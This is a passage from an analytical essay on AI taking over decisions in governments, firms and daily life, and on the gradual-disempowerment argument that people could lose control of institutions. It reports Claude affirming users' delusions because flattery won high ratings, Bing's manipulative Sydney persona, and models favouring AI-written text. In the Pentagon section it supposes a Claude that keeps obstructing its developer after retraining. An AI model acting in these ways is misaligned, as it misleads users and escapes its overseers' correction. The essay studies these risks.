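The worst harm came from the decisions people made next. Parents who couldn't document a small part of their costs often had to repay the whole year's benefit, which could be tens of thousands of euros, and the highest administrative court accepted this reading of the law until 2019. Without using the model, fraud teams also stopped payments to whole groups of parents because those parents used the same childminding agency. A parliamentary committee described the results in *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice", 2020),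 and the government resigned in January 2021. The authorities have since recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims.

Ministers and members of parliament had demanded a crackdown after a fraud by Bulgarian gangs came to light in 2013, and the government expected the extra checks to pay for themselves. The model served the crackdown. Its discrimination seems less deliberate, although somebody chose to give it nationality as an input. Switching the model off would have spared some families a check, but the rule about repaying everything would have stayed.

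### Albania's AI minister

In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented an AI system called Diella as a member of the cabinet. It would award all public tenders in which the government hires private companies, according to Semafor's *Albania appoints first AI minister to oversee public procurement* (2025). The Tirana Times reported that Rama promised tenders "100 percent free from corruption".

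Diella does not seem to have awarded any public contracts. It began in January 2025 as a chatbot on the government's website, and DW's *Edi Rama wants you to trust Diella, Albania's AI minister* (2025) reports that it was still there in October, as a smiling avatar that gave simple answers. In September 2026 the economy minister said the government aimed to bring AI into procurement by the following autumn, according to the Media and Information Agency's *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike*. Two months later, in a speech published in the agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*, Rama said that the government was ready to start building the new procurement system and that Diella was "preparing" to help with every stage. The agency added that people would continue to make the decisions.

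Hasanaliaj (2026), in *Albania's AI Turn*, asks who is in charge when algorithms shape the state's decisions. Formally, Rama is in charge, because the presidential decree that appointed him also made him directly responsible for Diella.

The plans give Diella more influence than that suggests. The law firm McCarthy Tétrault's *Albania makes history with AI cabinet member* lists four tasks: helping to draft contract terms, specifying who is eligible to bid, setting price limits, and checking that bidders' documents are complete. A human expert reviews the recommendations. All four tasks come before anyone picks a winner, so they belong to the second kind of power. A dishonest official would also want to interfere with these tasks, since an eligibility rule that only one company can meet decides the tender before the bids arrive.

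An incorruptible program wouldn't prevent corruption if corrupt people controlled its settings. Prosecutors accuse senior officials at the agency that built Diella of rigging tenders for a criminal group, according to IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026). They had not indicted anyone by August 2026, and Diella's own development wasn't among the tenders in question. So far Diella has mainly helped Rama present Albania as modern and serious about corruption while the country tries to join the European Union. Rama's figures suggest that ordinary reform has done more than Diella to reduce corruption in procurement. The share of procurement procedures without open competition fell from 31% in 2012 to 2.4% last year, before Diella had any role in them.

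### Government agencies with less publicity

AI that influences official decisions usually has no formal title. Public administrations in the Western Balkans are using more and more AI tools without a complete legal framework, according to a Radio Free Europe analysis relayed in *Inteligjenca Artificiale në Ballkanin Perëndimor po zgjerohet* (2026). Nevada's appeals tool is one example in the United States, and two others show how much depends on the setting in which the software is used.

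In January 2026 Medicare, the American health insurance programme for older people, began a trial called WISeR in six states. Before patients have certain treatments, such as some knee operations, private companies use AI to help decide whether Medicare should cover them. Only a licensed clinician can refuse a request, and the patient's doctor can resubmit it. But Medicare pays the companies a share of the spending they prevent, adjusted for measures of quality. This gives them a reason to tune the software towards refusing, and to hire clinicians who quickly agree with it. If the software did end up refusing too much, it would be doing what the payment formula written by officials rewards.

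In the other case, from 2025, Elon Musk's cost-cutting team had a program built to find contracts that the Department of Veterans Affairs could cancel. ProPublica's *DOGE Developed Error-Prone AI Tool to "Munch" Veterans Affairs Contracts* (2025) reported that the program gave a language model only about the first 2,500 words of each contract. It flagged more than 2,000 contracts as "munchable", and valued more than a thousand at $34 million each, although some were worth as little as $35,000. The department said that its staff reviewed the contracts before ending any. The engineer who wrote the program told ProPublica that nobody should simply run the code and do what it recommends.

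The staff made the final decisions, but the program had already determined which contracts needed defending. An official with a few minutes for each contract can correct an absurd price but will find it much harder to notice a wasteful contract that the program failed to flag.

### Hiring tools and the taste for AI text

Employers use software to sort job applications because each vacancy can attract hundreds. Derek Mobley sued the software company Workday for discrimination, saying that he had applied for more than 100 jobs through its system and got none. In 2025 a federal judge in California let the case go ahead on behalf of applicants aged 40 and over. Workday had told the court that employers rejected about 1.1 billion applications through its software during the period in question. It denies discriminating and says its customers make the hiring decisions. The judge had earlier allowed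 the claim that Workday acted as the employers' "agent", a legal term for someone who acts on another's behalf, because its software allegedly took part in decisions and didn't just apply the employers' rules.

In a 2025 experiment, Kyra Wilson and colleagues at the University of Washington tested how much an AI's recommendation influences the person making the final decision. They asked 528 people to choose candidates for interviews from equally qualified applicants of different races. With no AI, or with recommendations that favoured neither group, people chose white and non-white applicants at about the same rate. When the AI strongly favoured one group, people followed it in about 90% of cases, whichever group it was. The participants were online volunteers with nothing at stake, so professional recruiters might resist more, but recruiters are also more rushed, which might make them resist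 less.

Here the researchers chose the bias, but in *AI–AI bias* (2025) Walter Laurito and colleagues found one that apparently nobody chose. They had language models write their own versions of product descriptions, scientific abstracts and film summaries written by people. Other models, and a few human assistants, then chose between the products, papers or films after reading one version of each. The table shows how often they chose the one GPT-4 had described.

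| Type of text | Language models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Product descriptions | 89% | 36% |
| Paper abstracts | 78% | 61% |
| Film summaries | 70% | 58% |

The models strongly preferred GPT-4's product descriptions, while people preferred the human versions, so better writing by GPT-4 can't explain the models' preference there. GPT-4 may write better abstracts, since people liked those too. Only 13 people took part, so the percentages for people are rough.

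*AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (Jiannan Xu, Gujie Li and Jane Yi Jiang, 2025) tested whether language models favour their own writing when they assess CVs. The models rewrote parts of real CVs and then compared the versions. Most preferred their own text to the human original, even when the content was equally good. In a simulation covering 24 occupations, applicants who used the same model as the employer were 23% to 60% more likely to reach the shortlist than equally qualified people who wrote their own CVs.

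The preference for AI text doesn't help the employer find good staff. It may help the model's developer, if applicants learn that they need to subscribe to the model that will judge them. That would be a feedback loop like the ones in pricing and news feeds, in which applicants change how they write and future models learn from the result. But the preference still wouldn't amount to a de facto goal. Xu and colleagues more than halved the bias with simple measures, such as telling the model to ignore who wrote the text, and it didn't return in another way. A system pursuing the success of AI text would have been harder to stop.

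### From doing the work to supervising it

Most decisions in firms are less formal than a ruling or a tender, so it is harder to see who makes them. *Humans in the Loop* (Armstrong and Shah, 2026) describes a study by a group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) of more than 20 companies in health care, retail, finance and manufacturing. Where the companies used generative AI, employees did less of the work themselves and spent more time overseeing it. Some customer service staff, for instance, had moved from talking to customers to watching a bot do so.

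Armstrong and Shah compare this with machinists, who once worked a mill by hand and now watch it follow a computer program. Supervision can be skilled and well paid, as in a nuclear power station, or it can mean reading AI-generated text all day. They found that the technology had no consistent effect on the skills that jobs required. The effect depended a lot on managers, and the companies used the same kind of technology in different ways.

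The study describes a "cafeteria problem": writing a document or designing a product can mean consulting experts from several departments. Some companies now avoid many of these meetings by using AI to predict what the experts would say, based on what they wrote before. But a safety engineer who gives advice in person can also object to something new, which a prediction based on old documents may miss. The engineer would then lose a chance to stop a decision, even with the same job title. Experts don't lose influence everywhere, though. The most mature AI projects in the study often needed support and feedback from the experts closest to the work.

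Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) reports a similar pattern from interviews at 58 companies that use its AI model Claude. People described few layoffs but less hiring, and said that the most valuable uses often involved reorganising jobs around the AI. Anthropic was interviewing its own customers, so Claude was probably working fairly well for these firms. Less hiring may shift more authority to AI than layoffs would, because today's new recruits would later know enough to overrule the software.

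AI can do most of the work on a task while people still direct it. In October 2026 Google DeepMind, one of the most advanced AI companies, reported that AI wrote most of its production code, but that about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026).

That counts against the idea that authority moves to AI as fast as work does. But "steer or contribute" covers everything from designing a feature to correcting one line, and the figure doesn't measure how often an engineer chose between options the AI had suggested. To track how much real authority it keeps, a firm would need to count how often people reject or substantially change what the AI proposes, and check whether they were right to.

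Some advisers want firms to go further. In *No One Works Here*, Paul Cheek of MIT's business school argues that companies lose ground to competitors when they keep people involved in decisions that AI can make more efficiently, according to MIT Sloan's *‘No One Works Here’ urges firms to replace human bottlenecks*. Cheek may be right about many decisions, such as when to reorder office supplies. Keeping a person involved is also less useful if that person has stopped paying attention. Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and Samir Passi argued in August 2026 that people who must repeatedly approve an AI agent's actions may review each request less carefully, according to EconoTimes' *Researchers Warn AI Delegation Could Erode Human Influence*. A firm can respond by removing the approvals, but it keeps authority with people only if it instead asks for fewer approvals and makes sure people review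 each one carefully.

### People who hand over their own decisions

Individuals also delegate to AI without a manager telling them to. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for this in 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude during one week in December 2025. Two of the four authors work at Anthropic. *Who's in Charge?* defines people as situationally disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgments aren't authentically their own, or their actions don't match their values. Relying on an expert counts only if it has one of these effects, and losing a skill counts only if the person needs that skill to see reality accurately or to act on what they care about.

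A transcript rarely shows what someone really values, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for one of these things to happen in a conversation. Claude itself rated the transcripts on a four-step scale from none to severe.

| What the researchers counted | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Severe potential to distort beliefs about reality | 0.076%, or about 1 in 1,300 |
| Severe potential to distort value judgments, or actions | For each, between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 |
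| Signs that someone had acted on a distorted belief | 0.048%, or about 1 in 2,100 |
| Signs that someone had acted against their own values | 0.018%, or about 1 in 5,600 |

In the severe cases of distorted belief, Claude confirmed people's beliefs that a conspiracy was watching them or that they were prophets. In other conversations, people repeatedly asked what to write to a partner and seem to have sent Claude's words unchanged. Some came back with regrets, saying the message hadn't been them.

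Moderate or severe potential appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those about software. Sharma and colleagues point out that even rare problems affect many people. A chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential to distort someone's beliefs.

These rates could be too high or too low. The rates for actual harm are probably too low, because people who act on bad advice may never return to mention it. The ratings are also uncertain. Claude's ratings were within one step of human ratings over 95% of the time, but on a four-step scale, one step can be the difference between moderate and severe. In a separate set of conversations that users had chosen to rate, moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, possibly because the models changed or because different users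 started submitting ratings.

Anyone in these conversations could have ignored Claude, and formally they made every decision. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received a larger share of thumbs-up ratings than average, which fits Cheng and colleagues' finding that people trust a flattering chatbot more. So this behaviour most plausibly serves the goal of getting high ratings, a proxy that developers chose, with disempowerment as a side effect. The study covers private users of one company's chatbot, so it is a poor guide to how often referees or recruiters defer to AI, although they make the same kind of value-laden judgments about other people.

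### The Pentagon and the developer's influence

An AI system's users and the managers who bought it have an interest in it. So does the company that trains the model, which can influence how it behaves. In 2026 that influence became a matter of national security law in the United States.

The dispute began when Anthropic asked the Defense Department for assurances that it wouldn't use Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. On 25 September 2026 a federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). In August a federal court in California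 had found that a parallel designation under another law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. In October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

The two kinds of power help explain the government's reasoning. A general has formal authority over an operation and can overrule any plan that Claude helps to write. But the developer decides what the model learns, which requests it refuses and when a new version replaces it. The developer could therefore affect which plans reach the general, without anyone in the army knowing. A critic of the ruling can answer that Anthropic had stated its conditions openly, which is different from interfering secretly, and that every software supplier has some influence of this kind.

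Whoever is right about the law, the case is about an embedded model acting on its developer's goals, which is different from having goals of its own. Kenton and colleagues' test for agents can separate the two. Suppose that Anthropic's managers changed their minds about surveillance and retrained Claude to help with it. If Claude then helped, its earlier refusals would have been the company's policy, carried out through the model. If Claude kept obstructing surveillance, and found new ways to do so each time engineers removed an old one, that would be evidence of a goal that no longer belonged to the company.

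The ruling supports premise 2 less than it supports Wiener's worry that some people will use such machines to control others. It does support premise 4, because the judges accepted that influence over a model is influence over the institution that uses it. Switching suppliers would only transfer that influence to the new developer's staff. The Pentagon could prevent unwanted updates by running a fixed copy of a model on its own computers, but the copy would still behave as its developer had trained it to.

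## Whether institutions still serve people when they need them less

An institution that hands decisions to AI usually needs fewer people afterwards. This could affect more than their jobs, because an institution that needs people has a practical reason to look after them.

Jan Kulveit and five co-authors apply this idea to whole societies in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They argue that people could lose their influence over the economy, the state and culture as AI replaces them in a long series of small steps, each of which makes sense to whoever takes it. Their argument has six claims.

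1. Economies, governments and other large systems currently serve people's interests fairly well, but nothing guarantees that they will continue to.
2. Two things keep them doing so. People deliberately influence them, for example by voting and choosing what to buy, and the systems also need human work and thought.
3. If AI takes over the work, both kinds of influence weaken, and the systems may drift away from what people want.
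4. Where a system already rewards things that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people did.
5. The systems depend on each other, so a failure in one makes the others worse.
6. If they drift together, people could end up unable to command resources or affect what happens, and in the worst case unable to feed themselves.

Each of these steps could happen without an AI that seeks power. Ten thousand managers might each replace a retiring clerk with software because it costs less, and the software might do exactly what they bought it for.

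Kulveit and colleagues call the final outcome an existential catastrophe. By the standard in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, disempowerment counts as one only if people have lost both their influence and every realistic way of getting it back, so depending on AI isn't enough. A country that ran almost entirely on AI would not meet that standard if its people could vote to change the arrangement and the vote took effect.

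### Being needed and having a vote

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish explicit control, such as votes and purchases, from implicit alignment, which comes from a system's need for human work. Suppose a hospital costs $50 million a year and keeps 10,000 people well enough to work, each of whom pays $8,000 a year in tax. Their taxes total $80 million, so even a government that cared only about its budget would keep the hospital open. If software then takes half of their jobs, the tax falls to $40 million and that government would close it. The patients still need the hospital as much as before, but only explicit control, such as the threat of losing an election, can now keep it open.

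In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP, the value of everything the country produces in a year, and about 60% of GDP goes to workers as pay. The spending share is a rough guide to consumers' explicit control, since firms mostly make what people will buy. The pay share shows how much the economy still relies on human work. The two are linked because most households pay for what they buy out of their wages. The 70% overstates how much buyers decide, since it includes medical care that insurers and the government pay for.

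Implicit alignment offers limited protection because an institution that needs people's labour has a reason to keep them working, but not necessarily to serve them. Slave owners needed the people they enslaved. Foreign workers do most of the work in Qatar, yet they have fewer rights than its citizens. Being needed protects people best when they can also refuse to work or take their skills elsewhere.

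### How the economy, the state and culture weaken each other

In the economic part of the argument, firms switch to AI once it does a job more cheaply, because they would otherwise lose customers to competitors that use it. Households then earn less and buy less, so more of the economy serves other firms and governments, which may outbid households for land and electricity. People might still live comfortably but have little say in where the economy is going, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, people would struggle to meet their basic needs.

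A state that gets most of its revenue from AI companies needs its citizens' taxes less. If software also does the work of clerks, police and soldiers, citizens can no longer obstruct the state by refusing to work for it. Elections might continue, but a government that ignored the results would have less to fear from a general strike or a mutiny.

Culture differs from the other two because it shapes what people want. *Memetic Capture* (Sahoo, 2026) argues that beliefs and habits that badly harm a community tend to disappear with it, which limits how harmful a culture can become. AI weakens this limit because it can produce and spread ideas without being harmed by them. Sahoo expects AI to make more of the stories and songs people enjoy, choose which ones reach them, and replace some of the friends and teachers they would have discussed them with.

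Sahoo's small-scale example is Sydney, a moody and manipulative persona that Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes adopted in early 2023. People published their conversations with it, which were likely to become training data, and researchers found that they could easily prompt other companies' models to behave similarly. This suggests how a pattern could spread between models without anyone intending it, but it doesn't show that Sydney changed what any reader cared about.

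Sahoo also argues that cultural disempowerment makes itself hard to notice. Someone who has come to prefer an AI companion to their friends may not feel any loss, so they have no reason to resist. If this is right, people's contentment is poor evidence that they have lost nothing. But the same reasoning would let a critic call any change in taste a loss of freedom. Sahoo's claim that recommendation algorithms have already shifted elections also looks too confident, because some of the experiments on ranked feeds found no effect on political views.

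Losses in one area make losses in others harder to repair. Normally, people whose wages fell could vote for a government that taxed AI companies and shared out the money. That becomes harder if the government's revenue depends on those companies and voters rely on AI to explain the proposals. Sharma and colleagues suggest that there may be an earlier stage in which people compete for work against teams of humans and AI assistants. Such a team might win because it is faster, even if its human members have let the assistant's values replace their own. The work would then drift away from human values while people still held the jobs.

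### What oil states suggest

No society has yet been able to do without human work, but some governments hardly need their citizens' taxes. In 2001 the political scientist Michael Ross compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that countries more reliant on oil exports were less democratic. One explanation is that a government with oil money can keep taxes low, and people who pay little tax have less reason to demand a say. Another is that the government can spend oil money on police and soldiers.

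Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo disputed this "resource curse" in 2011. They objected that oil-rich countries may have been less democratic for other reasons, so they compared each country with its own past, in some cases back to 1800. Countries did not become more authoritarian as they relied more on oil and minerals, and in some comparisons they became more democratic. Jørgen Andersen and Ross reanalysed the data in 2014 and argued that the effect appeared only after the 1970s, when many governments took over their oil industries. Before that, foreign companies had kept much of the profit.

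If Andersen and Ross are right, the harm comes when the money goes straight to the state. The comparison would then apply best to a government that owned its AI industry or taxed a few large AI companies, and less well to one that taxed many small firms. But the effect is still disputed, and it is probably not strong enough to overturn an established democracy. Norway had long been a democracy when it found its first big oil field in 1969, and it has remained one. This suggests that a country does better if it has strong democratic institutions before its government stops needing people's taxes.

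Oil states also show that people can lose influence without becoming poor. Qatar provides its citizens with free health care and well-paid public jobs without taxing their wages, although they can't vote the government out. That is close to what Kulveit and colleagues mean by relative disempowerment. But even Qatar needs people to staff its ministries, kitchens and building sites, so we can't learn from oil states what a government would do if it needed nobody.

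### Whether wages or shares would protect people

In some economic models, human work keeps a lasting share of income even when machines do almost everything else. Suppose an operation takes an hour of a surgeon's time and an hour of computation, and each costs $100. The surgeon gets half the price. If the hour of computation falls to $1, the surgeon's share rises to 99%, because the operation still needs a surgeon. Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones showed in 2017 that this effect could keep labour's share of income high across the whole economy, as long as the tasks machines do can't easily replace the ones only humans do.

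This lasts only as long as some essential task still requires a human. If a machine learns to operate for $1 too, surgeons can no longer charge $100. In a 2025 model by the economist Pascual Restrepo, AI can do all valuable work, and wages settle at the cost of the computing power needed to replace each worker. People don't necessarily become poorer than they were before, but the rest of the economy grows so much that their share of the total approaches zero. This would leave workers with an income but almost no bargaining power, so the model supports the third claim of *Gradual Disempowerment* more than it counts against it.

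People could also keep their influence by owning the machines. Shareholders would receive the profits and could vote to replace the managers, however little human work the company used. But according to the Federal Reserve, the poorer half of American households owns only about 1% of company shares and mutual funds, not counting pension funds. If pay fell from 60% of GDP to 20% and the difference went to shareholders in today's proportions, those households would get about 0.4% of GDP in place of their lost wages. A government could tax the profits and share out the revenue, but people would then depend on the government continuing to do so.

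The owners would still have power. A selfish shareholder has good reason to vote against a new way of running the company if it would take away their control. Because this requires neither generosity nor coordination, critics of the argument expect AI to concentrate power in a few people's hands. Defenders can reply that a company whose owners meet to make decisions will lose to a rival that lets software decide in seconds. Most people would lose influence either way. But if a few owners keep control, somebody is still choosing the outcome, which is closer to Norbert Wiener's worry about some people using machines against the rest than to a society that nobody steers.

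### An AI representative for everyone

If ordinary people had capable AI of their own, it could warn them when a policy would reduce their influence and negotiate for them. Kulveit and colleagues recommended developing such representatives, and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt has called them one of the best approaches.

*Individual AI representatives don't solve Gradual Disempowerement* (Kulveit, 2025) argues that giving people their own AI representatives would help but wouldn't be enough, because companies and states would also have AI and could pay for much more of it. Someone who sues a large company today faces better lawyers, but those lawyers are human and sometimes lose to a cleverer opponent. A cheap AI model would probably have less chance against an expensive one running at full power.

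Kulveit also expects AI to help organisations more than individuals. A company now divides its thinking among thousands of employees, who misunderstand each other and want different things. Its AI systems could share information and plans easily. A million personal AI representatives would be harder to coordinate, because they would serve a million people with different aims. Kulveit concludes that, as well as these representatives, people would need something like a state whose purpose is to empower its citizens.

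This reply depends on how much greater intelligence helps in negotiations, and Kulveit acknowledges that nobody has a good theory of this. Kulveit's research group had AI systems bargain with each other to study the question, but cut the work back to almost nothing for lack of money. Extra intelligence may not help much in some disputes. If the law clearly entitles a tenant to get a deposit back, a basic AI that knows the law could be as useful as the landlord's expensive one. The basic AI would help less in a dispute over what the law should be.

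### Strikes, riots and politics

In *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026), the philosopher Petr Jedlička argues that *Gradual Disempowerment* and a similar scenario by Atoosa Kasirzadeh include positive feedback, in which one loss leads to another, but leave out negative feedback, in which people notice a loss and act to stop it. Society slides towards disaster in these scenarios with hardly any opposition, whereas new technology has often led to organised resistance.

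Jedlička adds that people respond to what they believe about AI as well as to what it does. A false rumour can ruin a sound bank if enough customers withdraw their money, and expectations about AI could likewise change politics before AI changes much else, a turning point Jedlička calls a "social singularity". Jedlička also expects countries' paths to diverge, and doubts that they will all end in the same permanent disempowerment, because the European Union has stricter AI rules than the United States and China's government controls both companies and public debate more tightly.

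An earlier paper by Kulveit and colleagues contains partial answers. They expect competition between states to put pressure on any country that holds back, and they think AI-equipped security forces could keep a revolution from succeeding. Jedlička's own historical examples are also mixed. The Luddites, English textile workers who smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, faced thousands of soldiers and a new law that made machine-breaking punishable by death, and they did not stop mechanisation.

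American screenwriters had more success in 2023, when they went on strike and won limits on how studios could use AI. Their strike worked because the studios needed scripts and had nobody else to write them. Strikes therefore depend on the same need for human work that Kulveit and colleagues expect to disappear. If they are right, strikes will get weaker as people gain more reasons to strike. Political resistance could last longer, since a vote counts the same whether or not the voter has a job.

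Jedlička accepts that the gradual scenario could unfold more or less as described for a long time before sudden unrest interrupted it. The disagreement is therefore partly about when the unrest would come, and whether people could still reverse the process by then.

### What the votes against data centres changed

American voters provided a small test of Jedlička's objection on 3 November 2026. Companies need data centres, large buildings full of computers, to train and run AI. Voters favoured limits on data centres in 40 of 41 local measures that day (Bonatesta, 2026, *Voters favored limiting data center development in 40 of 41 local ballot*). They had also favoured limits in the six local votes held earlier that year.

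Resistance was growing well before the election. By August, at least one city or county in most states had moved to pause data centre construction, according to Aton (2026) in *Coming to a county near you*. Voters were angry about electricity bills and pollution. They were also concerned about local control and the speed of building, according to Betz (2026) in *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message*. This resistance was the negative feedback that Jedlička says the gradual scenarios omit, and it arrived while AI was still spreading.

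The results were less uniform than the score of 40 to 1 suggests.

| What voters did | Measures | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Approved full bans | 5 | No new data centres |
| Approved partial bans | 12 | No large data centres, or none with narrow exceptions |
| Approved six-month pauses | 3 | A delay |
| Approved zoning rules, later public votes or financial guarantees | 5 | Conditions on some new projects |
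| Rejected rezoning, a new land use or terms for a deal | 6 | Obstacles to particular sites or deals |
| Took a position in a non-binding vote | 9 | None in law |

Nine of the 40 results had no legal force, and only five were complete bans. The one exception, in Harwood, North Dakota, is weak evidence of support for AI. Greenwood (2026), in *North Dakota town bucks trend by voting in favor of data centers*, reports that residents voted 325 to 105 against stricter reviews of large developments of many kinds, and that the measure would not have affected the huge data centre already planned there. The measure's supporters blamed its defeat on a campaign against it, according to *Residents challenge narrative behind data center vote* (Minot Daily News, 2026).

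Voters also had trouble stopping projects that officials had already approved. In Trenton, Ohio, about 80% of voters backed a ban on data centres that need more than 25 megawatts of power. The developer Prologis already had permits for a 250-megawatt data centre there and had spent more than $42 million on it. *New zoning laws threaten data center construction across US* (Giella, 2026) reports that Prologis sued the city nine days after the vote, arguing that the ban couldn't apply to its project. Developers elsewhere have also challenged local pauses in federal court, according to Law360's *Developers Allege Data Center Bans Defy Due Process*.

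Other projects can move to a different site. Kump (2026), in *Where Do the Data Centers Go When Every Town Says No?*, describes one in Boulder City, Nevada. The planning commission voted 6 to 1 in May against a data centre on city land. In June a federal agency approved one on public land nearby, and in July the developer withdrew its application to the city. In November the city's voters refused to allow data centres on another piece of land, but they had no say over the federal site. A 2025 West Virginia law goes further and exempts certified data centres from local rules on matters such as zoning and noise.

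The industry keeps building data centres and finds another site when a town refuses one, so it shows both persistence and plasticity. But people in companies want the data centres and choose the sites, so explaining this behaviour doesn't require a goal that nobody chose.

State governments could make it much harder for data centres to move elsewhere. Kump cites an estimate by the research firm Cleanview that about 40% of planned US data centre capacity is in states whose newly elected governors promised to stop or pause construction. One of these states is Texas, where the new governor takes office in January 2027. If these governors keep their promises, the 2026 votes will have done more than move data centres to neighbouring counties. Some cities have acted since the election. Edmond, Oklahoma, extended its pause until June 2027 (Greenwood, 2026, *More cities move to ban data centers after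 midterm backlash*).

None of the votes changed how institutions use AI. A benefits office in a town that has banned data centres can still run its appeals software on computers in another state, and the people who voted for the ban can still ask a chatbot for advice. A shortage of data centres might raise the price of AI and slow its spread. But voters were mostly reacting to things they could see, hear or find on a bill, and a model that ranks some claimants last is harder to notice than a data centre next door.

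The votes are strong evidence against the view that the public is passive. They are weaker evidence against the rest of the argument, because these voters also had influence through the taxes and work that the state and the economy still needed from them. We can't tell from what happened in 2026 how much a vote would achieve if that need disappeared.

### Signs of disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues recommend tracking human influence, for example through labour's share of income and AI's role in culture and government. Several existing statistics are relevant to the argument, though no single number would be enough.

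| Measure in the United States | Recent value | Sign of disempowerment |
|---|---|---|
| Workers' share of income in businesses outside farming | 53.8% in the third quarter of 2025 | A long fall as AI takes over tasks |
| Consumer spending as a share of GDP | About 68% in 2025 | A fall as firms sell more to each other |
| Income and payroll taxes as a share of federal revenue | About 84% in the 2024 financial year | A fall as the state relies less on people's earnings |
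| Local votes in November 2026 that favoured limits on data centres | 40 of 41, of which 31 had legal force | Projects going ahead despite binding votes |

The first figure was the lowest since records began in 1947. It uses a narrower measure than the 60% above, so the difference between the two doesn't show a decline. Labour's share also dropped sharply in the 2000s, long before firms had today's AI, and economists attribute that drop to causes such as globalisation and the growth of very large companies. A further drop would be better evidence of AI's effect if it were concentrated in the industries that use the most AI. The other two economic figures show that the United States still relies heavily on people's spending and earnings. On these measures, it is far from the society that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

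Culture is harder to measure. The marketing firm Graphite estimated in 2025 that AI wrote about half of the new web articles it sampled, but that people wrote 86% of the articles that appeared in Google's search results. Both figures are rough because programs that detect AI text make mistakes. Even so, AI's share appears much larger among published articles than among those people are likely to read.

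Sahoo proposes an index that weights works by how much attention they get. It combines four scores:

C-HII = w₁ × production + w₂ × selection + w₃ × participation + w₄ × diversity

Production is the share of popular works made by people, and selection is the share of cases in which people decided what to show. Participation measures how much people interact with each other rather than with AI, and diversity compares the variety of AI-made and AI-selected culture with that of human culture. The weights, w₁ to w₄, add up to 1, and a citizens' assembly would help set them.

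An average like this can hide a serious loss. With equal weights, a country that scored 90, 20, 80 and 70 would have an index of 65. If participation then fell to 60 as people talked more to AI, while diversity rose to 90, the index would still be 65. Sahoo's plan deals with this by requiring a review whenever any of the four scores falls too far within a year.

None of these figures directly measures whether people could still reverse a change they disliked. That ability separates dependence from permanent disempowerment, and testing it requires an actual attempt. An agency could run its appeals by hand for a week each year and publish how many it decided. For voters, the nearest current equivalent is in Trenton, where four out of five supported a limit and a federal court has yet to decide whether it applies to the data centre they wanted to stop.

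## When many embedded systems would count as one agent

Kulveit and colleagues describe a society that drifts away from what people want with nothing steering it. Premise 5 goes further and claims that the influence of thousands of separate AI systems could cohere into a single civilisational agent. To test this claim, we need to know what makes a collection of parts one agent rather than many or none.

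### Four conditions for unity

According to List, an agent must represent the world, have goals and act on both. Many systems could together do this only if they met four conditions, at least roughly.

1. Shared information: what one part learns affects what the others do.
2. A common goal: one goal predicts what the parts do better than separate goals would.
3. Coordinated action across institutions: parts in different institutions adjust to each other in ways that serve the goal.
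4. A joint response: when someone blocks one part, other parts change what they do so that the outcome still comes about.

Without shared information, the parts have no common picture of the world to act on. If software in a Nevada benefits office detects that longer forms lead to fewer appeals, but that information never reaches software in an Ohio bank, the two systems are at most two separate agents. Departments of a single firm also hide things from each other, so the condition can require only that the parts share enough of the important information.

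The parts also need a common goal. In a tug of war, each team feels the other's pull through the rope and reacts within a second, but we wouldn't call the two teams one agent, because their goals conflict.

People can also share information and a goal without acting together. A hundred thousand people who read about the same famine and want it to end are not an agent if each sends ten pounds to whichever charity comes to mind. A relief agency comes much closer to being one, because it has some people buy grain and others drive it to the villages that need it.

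Even carefully coordinated systems can fall short of being one agent. At a firework display, a timer sets off hundreds of rockets in a precise order, but if one fails, the rest go off exactly as before. Systems respond jointly when they show persistence and plasticity as a whole, which here would mean the other rockets adjusting to the failure.

Nobody meets these conditions perfectly. Someone may set an alarm at night to get up early, then switch it off in the morning to keep sleeping. So it makes sense to treat unity as a matter of degree.

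### An ant colony, a cartel and a traffic jam

In 1989 Simon Goss and colleagues gave a colony of Argentine ants a bridge to food with one short branch and one long one. Ants leave scent as they walk, and those on the short branch got back sooner, so scent built up faster there. Soon most of the ants were using the short branch, though no ant had compared the two routes. The biologist Deborah Gordon found that harvester ants switch jobs. When she scattered toothpicks around a nest entrance, more ants came out to clear them and fewer went foraging.

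In the early 1990s, five companies from the United States, Japan and South Korea secretly fixed the price of lysine, an additive for animal feed. They reported their sales to each other every month and agreed how much each would sell. A company that had sold too much by the end of the year was supposed to buy lysine from one that had sold too little. The cartel collapsed after an executive at one of the companies recorded its meetings for the FBI.

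Traffic jams can form without an accident or a narrow stretch of road. In an experiment published in 2008, Yuki Sugiyama and colleagues asked 22 people to drive round a circular track at a steady speed. Small differences between the drivers soon grew into a jam, which moved backwards round the track as cars joined at the back and left from the front.

| | Ant colony | Lysine cartel | Traffic jam |
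|---|---|---|---|
| Shared information | Scent trails and contact between ants | Monthly sales reports | Each driver sees only nearby cars |
| Common goal | Feeding and protecting the nest | Higher prices | None, since every driver wants to get out |
| Coordinated action | Ants switch between jobs | Agreed quotas in several countries | None |
| Joint response | Other ants fill a gap | Members buy from each other to restore the quotas | None, since the jam dissolves if drivers leave bigger gaps |

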